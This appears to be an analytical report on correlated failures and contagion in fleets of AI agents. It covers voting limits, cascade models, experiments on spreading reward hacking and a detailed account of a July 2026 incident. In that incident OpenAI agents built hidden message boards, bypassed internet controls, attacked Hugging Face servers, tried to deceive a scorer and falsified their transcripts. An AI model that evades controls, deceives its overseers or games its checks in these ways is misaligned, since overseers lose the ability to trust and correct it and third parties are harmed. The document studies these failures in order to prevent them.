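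Voting can't select a correct answer if no model gave one. For Chen's 67 models, this limits any method of choosing among their answers to 94.8% accuracy on the mathematics problems. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect method would gain about 11 percentage points.

Tunctürk and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small study of a pipeline that reads chemical hazard records. Three models each read the official pages for nine substances ten times and listed the hazard codes. A list counted as correct only if it matched the official record exactly.

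| | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 90 |

The vote did far better than the weakest model but no better than the best. It worked well because Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same substance. But Gemini failed on only one substance and Qwen on three, so their failures could easily have fallen on different substances by chance. Nine substances are too few to reliably measure how correlated the models' errors are.

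The software that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and enough models fail to spoil the vote with probability F, the whole arrangement fails with probability

v + (1 − v)F

which can never be lower than v, however many models vote. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if the voter failed 5% of the time, the arrangement would fail on 8.3% to 10.8% of requests. That is hardly better than their range for Gemini alone, 8.2% to 12.6%. The one failure of the vote in their study came from this part of the system. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and the fallback rule required the two remaining models to agree on every code. Qwen had left one out, so the vote lost it.

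### The claim that a correlation of 0.99 is tolerable

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for voting. It describes a system from the company Lyzr that splits work into small actions and has five agents perform each action. If the vote is close, the system brings in as many as eight more agents. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing, using models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

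That would be possible if the errors were independent, since a vote among 13 such models would be wrong about once in a million actions. Patel and colleagues recognise that errors may be correlated, and give this formula for the error rate of the vote:

(1 − ρ)P + ρp

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, p is the error rate of one agent, and P is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent. The paper concludes that the system could meet its target even if ρ were about 0.99.

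Patel and colleagues' own formula contradicts this. The vote's error rate is at least ρp, because with probability ρ the agents are all right or all wrong together. With p at 5%, ρp alone exceeds 3.4 in a million once ρ is above about 0.00007. The mistake is in their algebra. For a target T, the largest tolerable correlation is (T − P)/(p − P), but they have p − T in the numerator, which gives one minus the right answer.

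Patel and colleagues measured correlations far above this limit: 0.42 for one model, 0.18 when they varied the randomness of its output, and 0.08 for models from different families. Even at 0.08, the formula gives at least 4,000 errors per million actions, more than 1,000 times the reported rate of 3.4. The formula is only one possible way to estimate the error rate, since correlations between pairs do not determine how often a majority fails. To support the reported rate by testing, they would need about 880,000 actions in a row without an error. They do acknowledge that voting cannot correct a mistake that all the agents share.

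### What can be certified without assuming independence

Suppose an operator has tested copies only one at a time and found that each fails with probability at most p. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, two copies could both fail with probability p. A two-out-of-three vote could fail with probability 1.5p, because the expected number of failures among three copies is at most 3p and each wrong vote requires at least two. Testing copies separately therefore cannot show that redundancy improves reliability.

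Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing also cannot establish independence when failures are very rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both should fail on the same task once in 10 billion. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 30 billion tasks without a joint failure.

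The simplest solution is to run the whole voting system and count its failures. The rule of three then applies to the system's failure rate, however the copies' errors are related. This requires as many tasks as testing a single copy to the same standard, and three times the computing.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives a method for finding a guaranteed minimum success rate for a full arrangement of agents when an operator has only measured how often smaller groups succeed together. The method considers every pattern of joint success and failure that fits the measurements, allowing for random error, and finds the one with the worst result. The researchers tested it on four copies that had worked on the same 717 missions and had all succeeded on 53% of them. Using the results for single copies and pairs, the method could guarantee a success rate of only 25%. Adding the results for groups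 of three raised the guarantee to 41%.

Fitting a standard model of dependence instead gives a more precise answer, but if the model is wrong, more data can make that answer less trustworthy. In a simulation, the researchers created two situations with identical results for single components and pairs. All three components succeeded 39% of the time in the first situation and 33% in the second. The fitted model assumed the first. When the second was true, the model's 95% lower limit was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions but in only 1% of trials with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

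Operators also tend to watch results continuously and may stop testing when the results look good, which makes an ordinary confidence limit unreliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* handles this with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on success at each task, at odds that would be fair if the system's success rate equaled the minimum acceptable rate. If the true chance of success never exceeds that minimum, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. An operator can therefore check after every task and certify the system once the gambler has 20 units. The copies' errors can be related in any way, and so can successive tasks, as long as the minimum is compared with the chance of success on each task given everything that came before.

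This does not reduce the number of trials needed to rule out rare failures. Even with the largest possible bets, the gambler needs about three million successes in a row to certify a failure rate below one in a million, the same number the rule of three requires. The certificate also does not cover a new model, a different mix of tasks or a trigger that has not yet occurred.

### Different evidence and different tests

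*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* measures how exposed a group of reviewers is to faulty information by counting the fewest faults that could mislead enough of them to approve a bad action. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five reviewers. If three of them read the same monitoring feed, the count may be one, because a single stale feed could mislead all three. Adding reviewers does not help if the system still needs only three approvals, because those three can still approve the action. The operator has to require more approvals or give reviewers separate sources of evidence.

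Separate sources can be hard to identify, because two reviewers may query different services that read from the same database. Three copies of one model with separate sources can withstand a single faulty source that would mislead three different models if they all relied on it. The copies would still share any weakness in their weights. The paper derives these results mathematically and checks them in a simulation with programmed faults, so they do not show how often real reviewers are misled.

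A different kind of check can catch errors that the copies share. In the Mistral experiment, ordinary code identified all 2,177 missions on which both copies had failed. The shop could use a simple rule that rejects any refund larger than the original payment. A check that catches half of all errors, whether or not the copies share them, halves the failure rate. A second copy that repeats 90% of the first copy's errors can reveal at most the other 10% by disagreeing. A copy might do better if it reviewed finished work instead of repeating the task, since recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, but these experiments did not test that.

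Tests can also miss shared mistakes. One test with a long, flat triangle and a known answer could have exposed the circle mistake in every program that contained it, but only if someone had thought to include that triangle. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suspect that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If so, an agent that writes tests for its own copies may leave out the cases they get wrong. The bank's record of the original payment provides a check that does not depend on the model's choice of tests.

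## How one agent's failure spreads to others

The copies of Mistral Small that worked side by side failed together without seeing each other's output. When agents can see each other's output, as they often can in a working fleet, a failure in one copy can also spread to others that would have succeeded on their own. Another agent may use the wrong result, imitate the behaviour that led to it, or take on more of the failed agent's work than it can handle.

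### Wrong results, copied behaviour and shifted load

One agent's mistake spreads when another agent builds on it, as when the factory's purchasing agent ordered materials based on a misread chart. The mistake stops spreading if an agent checks the result against an independent source, or if later steps do not depend on it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs of agent systems from the original mistake to the visible failure, which came a median of five steps later. Often, one agent formed a false belief about its task and sent it to another, which acted on it. Evidence against the mistake was often available. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained contradicting evidence that no agent used. The system detected a problem in 41% of them but did not respond effectively. The study covers only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents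 catch such mistakes in time.

A behaviour spreads when an agent copies how another handled a task or follows an instruction that another wrote down. That agent then becomes an example for others. A habit such as skipping a check can spread to agents with quite different tasks, whereas a wrong figure matters only to agents that need it. The spread stops if agents reject the behaviour or never read the message or file that carries it.

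When agents fail but their work remains, the other agents have to take it on. Suppose the shop's 500 refund agents normally run at 80% of capacity. If 50 halt, the other 450 run at 89%. If 101 halt, the remaining 399 have to do the work of 400 and start to fall behind. If overloaded agents also crash, each crash leaves more work for the rest, and soon none are left, even though no agent has passed a mistake to another. Spare capacity prevents this collapse, and so does turning away some of the work.

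Agents can keep a shared service overloaded by retrying failed requests. Suppose a database can complete 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 800. After a brief outage, agents retry each failed request up to three times. While overloaded, the database completes only 500 requests a minute because it spends half its effort on requests that agents have already given up on. Traffic then settles at about 2,300 requests a minute, and the database stays overloaded after the original fault has gone. If agents stopped retrying, traffic would return to 800 a minute and the database would recover.

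### The branching model

Wrong results and copied behaviour spread much like an infection. The simplest model is a branching process, in which each failed agent makes some number of others fail, each of those does the same, and so on. The average number is the reproduction number, R. Counting the first failure, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, so a small change in R matters much more when R is close to 1.

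Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of failures that each failed agent causes follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when there are many possible events, each with a small, independent chance. At R = 0.9, 41% of initial failures then cause no others, while a few cause hundreds.

In the example fleet of 10,000 agents, about one failure every five days starts on its own. At R = 0.9, each would lead to an average of ten failures, including the first, so the fleet would have about two failures a day.

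If R is above 1, the sum has no limit. The chain either dies out early by luck or keeps growing until something stops it. Let q be the chance that it dies out. That happens only if every chain started by the first agent's contacts also dies out, which for the Poisson distribution gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

At R = 1.5, q is 0.42, so there is a 58% chance that one failure spreads through the fleet.

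| R | Average total failures | Chance of fleet-wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% |
| 2 | no limit | 80% |

At R = 1.5, the example fleet would wait less than nine days on average for a failure that spreads widely.

The chance of fleet-wide spread also depends on how evenly agents pass failures on. If a few agents do most of the spreading, more chains of failure die out before reaching one of them. At R = 1.5, switching to a more uneven distribution (the geometric) raises the share of failed agents that affect no others from 22% to 40% and lowers the chance of fleet-wide spread from 58% to 33%.

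### Finite fleets, clusters and recovery

The model assumes an endless supply of agents that have not yet failed. In a real fleet, as failures spread, more of the agents that a failed agent contacts have already failed, so the effective R falls. If agents meet at random and stay failed, a large outbreak at R = 1.5 ends after reaching about 58% of the fleet. The chance of a large outbreak is also about 58%, because both figures come from the same equation.

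The spread slows further when an agent's contacts mostly talk to each other, because others have already exposed many of the agents it reaches. But an operator may not know which agents are in contact. During the July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI's agents communicated through unauthorized channels.

Agents can also recover. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim that moves through a team in rounds. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

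βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads the output of k others, ρ is simply k. An agent holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so βρ/δ plays the role of R.

When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to data from agent teams, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but δ was at most 0.025, meaning that agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had adopted it. With δ so close to zero, R is too large to be informative, and an error spreads until it has reached every agent it can or the task ends.

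### Thresholds and overloads

In the branching model, each contact with a failed agent has its own chance of causing a failure. In the threshold model that the sociologist Duncan Watts published in 2002, an agent fails only when a large enough share of its neighbours has failed. If the threshold is 20%, one failed neighbour is enough to make an agent with five neighbours fail, but not an agent with six. A single failure can therefore spread at first only through agents with five or fewer neighbours. If enough of these agents are connected to each other, their combined failures can make the well-connected agents fail too.

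Adding connections can have opposite effects in the two models. If the chance of a failure spreading through each contact stays the same, more contacts always raise R. In Watts's model, more contacts can stop a cascade, because one failed neighbour becomes a smaller share of an agent's neighbours. When connections are almost dense enough to stop cascades altogether, cascades are very rare but reach almost the whole network, so a long record of contained failures is poor evidence that the next one will stay contained.

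In a power grid, by contrast, when a line disconnects, its current immediately moves to other lines and may overload one far away. In August 2003, a cascade of these failures cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. How far a cascade spreads depends mostly on how close the remaining lines are to their limits. Similarly, the 500 refund agents can lose 100 copies at 80% load before the rest are overloaded, but only 25 at 95%. A value of R measured at low load would therefore not predict how failures spread at high load.

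Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed three weeks of posts by 90,704 agents on MoltBook, a social network where only AI agents can post. Each further exposure to a phrase added less to an agent's chance of adopting it. This is some evidence against thresholds, which should make the chance rise ever faster with repeated exposure. Most cascades were small, and those at least ten times as large were about 37 times as rare.

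This is weak evidence, because Yee and Koh inferred copying from shared phrases as short as two words, which agents can easily produce independently. Their two statistical models also give conflicting results. In one, the first exposures make adoption more likely, while in the other, each exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption.

Conventions, such as an agreed name for something, seem to have a tipping point. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments in which a committed minority changed the convention of a whole population of language-model agents. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that agents that show no bias when tested alone can develop a shared one through repeated interaction. An agent trying to agree with others has reason to wait for several examples,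 but one that needs a figure for its next step will usually take the first it gets.

### What identical copies change

Suppose each failed agent has ten contacts, and each contact has an independent 8% chance of failing as a result. R is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, so each initial failure leads to five failures on average, including itself.

Identical copies tend to be vulnerable to the same faults. Suppose instead that one type of fault in ten makes 80% of contacts fail, and the other nine affect none. The average R is still 0.8, but nine in ten initial failures stay with one agent. The remaining type has R = 8, so it is almost certain to start a large outbreak, which will reach nearly every copy if agents meet at random. In the example fleet, the average number of failures per initial failure rises from five to about 1,000.

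That fleet would have a fleet-wide failure about every 50 days. Until the first one, the operator would see only isolated failures and might estimate R as zero. Even though a tenth of all faults are contagious, there is a 35% chance that the first ten are all isolated. That chance falls below 5% only after 29 faults, which would take nearly five months.

Experiments suggest that whether an idea spreads among agents depends on both the idea and the model. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. One agent in a team of six was given an idea to spread while the others worked on a coding project. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Haiku did, however, readily adopt a devotion to whales. In a fleet of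 one model, an idea that persuades one copy will therefore probably persuade most of the others.

### Errors in teams of agents

According to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), it is an open problem when interactions between agents amplify errors and when they reduce them. Experiments on how teams are organised partly answer this question.

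Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They put an outdated notice about a data migration into one agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, including in teams with a reviewer.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent hands out the work, an error that started with the central agent reached every agent, but one that started with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

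The spread to every agent is probably close to a worst case, because models learn to treat standing instructions as authoritative. In most of the tests where Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim through ordinary messages instead, it reached the final result in at most 12% of runs.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget.

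| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates the extra computing work that results from poor coordination, so the figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they make 17 times as many errors. The third column, calculated from the average success rates, shows that independent agents failed only 18% more often than one agent and that the other teams did about as well as one agent. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio of failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

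A ratio of 17 would be impossible for teams this small. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if a team fails whenever any of its n agents makes an uncorrected error, it fails at most n times as often as one agent, and the teams in the main comparison had at most four agents. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so no error could spread between them. A final step joined their outputs, including any mistakes.

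Teams that checked their work through a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. Teams of independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent. But messages between agents used computing power that could have gone to the task, so fewer errors did not always mean more successes. A central coordinator raised the success rate by 81% in financial analysis but halved it in a planning game where each step depended on the one before. In these tests, the kind of task mattered more than how the team was organized.

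### Behaviours that spread through populations

*Agent Smith* (2024) showed early on how fast a failure could spread in principle. It simulated up to one million copies of one model that chatted in random pairs and remembered images they had received. After one copy received a specially altered image, the infection spread exponentially and reached almost all the others. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, one becomes a million in only 20 rounds, though real agents rarely meet at random.

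Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether ideas survive long chains of contact. Pairs of agents exchanged messages, then lost their context, so an idea could persist only if an agent had written it to a file. Some ideas spread through ten successive agents. If each contact passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is more than five if the probability is 20%.

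The messages often changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems became a general appeal to treat other minds seriously, but it spread as well as before. An operator who searched for the original wording would have missed many of the later copies.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and agents were told not to write code just to get past it. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

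In a separate test of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. The rate was high even with no accepted cheats in the record because the instructions said that any code that passed the tests would be accepted.

To study how cheating spreads over longer distances, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. None of the code was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

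Contact with a cheater does not explain all of the cheating. In the first round, 11% of agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these agents must have cheated for another reason. One possible reason is seeing others fail. In a separate test by Vaid, cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail. Cheating also varied by problem, and none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem contained a cheat. The gap between 44% and 2% may therefore partly reflect differences between problems.

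Susceptibility again depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid notes that other researchers, using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so resistance in one test does not guarantee it in another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) finds that cheating can spread through shared code and memory, even from agents based on small models to stronger ones.

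*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R for harmful instructions that spread between personal assistants through documents their users shared. In simulations with 30 assistants, each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. R then fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. By then, the instructions had reached 60% to 100% of the agents, depending on the run and the model.

Infections grew steadily rather than exponentially, at about one new agent every two time steps, because agents only occasionally came across an infected document. The spread was also uneven. About 53% of infected agents infected nobody, compared with about 40% expected under a Poisson distribution, and the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an agent's memory may therefore help only temporarily if the agent can read such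 a document again.

### Correction by checkers and peers

A central checker has to be very good to protect a large team. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different parts of a task provide no redundancy, since one wrong part can spoil the whole. Suppose each of n agents makes an error with probability p, and the checker catches a share d of errors. The team fails with probability

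1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

A team of n agents is as reliable as one agent doing one part if the team's checker catches a share d of errors equal to about 1 − 1/n. This is 75% of errors for a team of four and 99% for a team of 100.

Checking every message can stop errors before they build up. Xie and colleagues added software that splits messages into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed and sends contradictory ones back. The software kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Early correction also leaves less to repair. In one workflow, an average of one round of work was contaminated before a correction at the second step, compared with 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth.

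Warnings from other agents can work well too. In one of Vaid's tests, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw one cheater and no warning. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. In the networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them.

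Some agents avoid conflict without being warned. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents on MoltBook, finds that early hostile posts made later replies more hostile, but that agents usually withdrew instead of escalating.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour just by interacting with other agents, and that repeating their system prompts often made the drift worse.

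Detecting a bad agent is not always enough. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) placed misaligned agents in four-player teams in a cooperative cooking game and ran 720 episodes. Teams coped best when a single message identified the agent responsible and explained what was going wrong.

In another of Vaid's tests, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. They may have learnt from it how to pass a test that honest code could not. Warnings were also much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents given the same warning, 20% cheated when the example cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

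## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In the experiments on spread, researchers planted an error or a cheat and counted how many agents it reached. In July 2026, a failure spread through a real fleet. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July and deals mostly with security and training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did between July 7 and 13. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

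### Early signs

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package manager, asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for Artifactory, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this several times. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On June 27 a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were also using the board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By late on July 4 the agents had overloaded Artifactory so badly that it went down, a failure like that of the overloaded database in the earlier example.

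While restoring the service, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential, which also wiped the board. But the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI's coding agents had a clean monitoring record under a different operational profile, because OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on coding work inside the company rather than on training and tests.

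### Five days in July

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI restarted, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on Artifactory, which became the main message board. By the end of July 13, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

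Within four hours, the agents found a general way to work out the flags, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI was not running.

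Agents exploited weaknesses in shared software to get past the controls that kept them off the internet. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and it posted them on the board. The attack began in earnest the next morning. By July 13 agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

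Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about agents' activity in OpenAI's systems started the investigation that traced the attack to its agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists this delay of about a week among the main findings.

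### What the agents had in common

The first shared cause was a set of tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved any of a group of 198. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The impossible tasks were unintentional, because it is hard to tell whether a given weakness in a program really lets an attacker in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have a weakness that does not. That is more than the share of tasks OpenAI's models had never solved, possibly because OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

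Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part, so a large budget made things worse. The effects of budget and task difficulty are hard to separate, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps going until its budget runs out.

The agents also shared a training history. The model behind most of the attack was trained in May and June, while the first board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and every copy launched in July had the resulting weights.

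This is a plausible cause, but nobody has compared the model with one trained without a board. OpenAI thinks the habit began as a side effect of teaching models to work together using an official collaboration tool. It says only that the training "likely" made the idea of using Artifactory more obvious.

The last shared cause was Artifactory itself. The shared credential explains the first board better than the second, because OpenAI had removed it by July 7 and agents built the second board without it. Removing the credential did little good while Artifactory still let separate agents see traces of each other's activity.

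### How the board grew

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the main board, and after six hours, 76 had. If the number had kept growing 53-fold every three hours, it would have reached about 2,800 by then.

Growth was probably fast at first because many agents with impossible tasks were already searching Artifactory for a way out when the board appeared, and they found it almost at once. Later growth would then have depended on how quickly other agents got stuck and how many new ones OpenAI launched. Many of the 1,200 came from batches that started on July 10 and 11. This explanation fits the fast start and slow later growth better than a chain in which each agent recruits a few more.

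Being copies probably made it easier for the agents to join. The founding message was a few cryptic words about a missing step in one task, yet other agents understood it immediately and worked out how to reply. METR suggests they could do this because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some agents formed teams with duplicates that had exactly the same task.

Separate copies also repeatedly came up with the same ideas. The founder of the main board did not know that another board had appeared on Artifactory about five hours earlier. On July 9 and 10, two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents copied the second.

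Participation in the attack rose much more abruptly than membership of the board. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were already involved when, early on July 11, one agent showed that it could extract data from a Hugging Face server. Within hours, more than 90% were involved. Agents that reached the board after that joined the attack very quickly.

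The 90% figure uses a broad definition of taking part. METR's classifier counted any activity that clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials, and some agents may have helped only briefly. The figure also excludes agents that had stopped before the attack. About 58% of all agents that ever used the board took part.

### What the agents achieved together

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator of efforts to fool the scorer. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it.

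A single agent could not have done some of this work. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never learn on its own how the scorer works. On the board, agents nearing the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and others used the results. One experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents pressed reluctant volunteers to go ahead, arguing that the results would save hundreds of their peers.

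METR believes that agents of similar ability working alone, even very long-lived ones, probably could not have reached several of these milestones, but it did not test this. The agents had not found a way around the imagined check by July 13. They also overwrote each other's work, argued over who was in charge and prepared for events that never happened. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

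The group was hard to stop by removing its members. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. Activity fell, but the remaining agents continued and copied private source code on July 13.

As with the infected documents in the experiment on personal assistants, stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind, and later agents used it. Later agents rediscovered the board and adopted its conventions. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier ones had stored on Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.

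### Independent failures, a shared trigger or contagion

If every agent independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one agent in a fleet of 30,000 does so is 95%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to finding an exposed credential or a weakness in someone's server. With so many agents searching for days, only one had to succeed.

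The agents did not join the attack independently of one another. In the busiest hour, between 08:00 and 09:00 on July 11, 100 agents joined. If the 700 had joined at random times over the three days after the credentials appeared, the average would have been about ten an hour. Without the board, a successful agent would have been only one attacker, but the board gave hundreds of others the same credentials and methods within hours.

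A shared trigger explains why so many agents had the same goal. METR had AI reviewers classify the reasons those 100 agents gave in their reasoning, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
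| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents therefore did not need another agent to recruit them. They had similar tasks and the same mistaken belief about the scorer, and the news from Hugging Face looked useful to all of them. However, METR did not check these classifications closely, and the mistaken belief had itself passed between agents. The founder, for example, stated it as a fact in its notes to its successor.

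An impossible task alone was not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the 898 tasks, at least 4,400 in a fleet of 20,000 or more had an unsolved one. About 1,200 agents used the board, so at most about 27% of those with unsolved tasks did. The others may have had smaller budgets or never looked in the right place.

The best evidence for contagion comes from a different behaviour, in which agents falsified parts of their own transcripts to make it look to the scorer as if they had solved their tasks honestly. At least three agents apparently found a way to do this before anyone had publicised one, but their methods did not spread. On July 9 another agent posted a ready-made method. At least 30 agents had falsified something by the end of that day, and at least 96 by July 13. METR reconstructed the times, so the order of the first few cases is uncertain,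 but independent invention can't easily explain so many successes so soon after the post.

Even then, only about 7% of the agents in METR's data did this, compared with more than 90% of the 533 that joined the attack. Early attempts at falsification had crashed some agents' own runs, which may have discouraged others. A single figure for how contagious behaviour was on this board would be misleading.

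One agent's reasoning combined both kinds of cause. It recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task was a condition it shared with the other agents, and it learned through the board what its peers were doing.

| Model | What it explains | What it does not explain | Data needed to test it |
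|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Why at least one agent started a board and one found a way in | Why 100 agents joined in one hour | The number of agents launched, with their tasks and budgets |
| Shared trigger | Why agents with unsolved tasks dominated the board and wanted the same things | Why most agents with such tasks never used it | The behaviour of similar agents that could not see a board |
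| Contagion | Why methods became common soon after someone posted them | Why separate agents had the same ideas | What each agent had read before it joined |

The events of July 11 have features of both the contagion and shared-trigger models. One agent wrote the post about Hugging Face, as in contagion, but hundreds could read it at about the same time, as with a shared trigger. A message board lets one agent reach everyone who is reading, rather than only a few contacts, as in the branching model.

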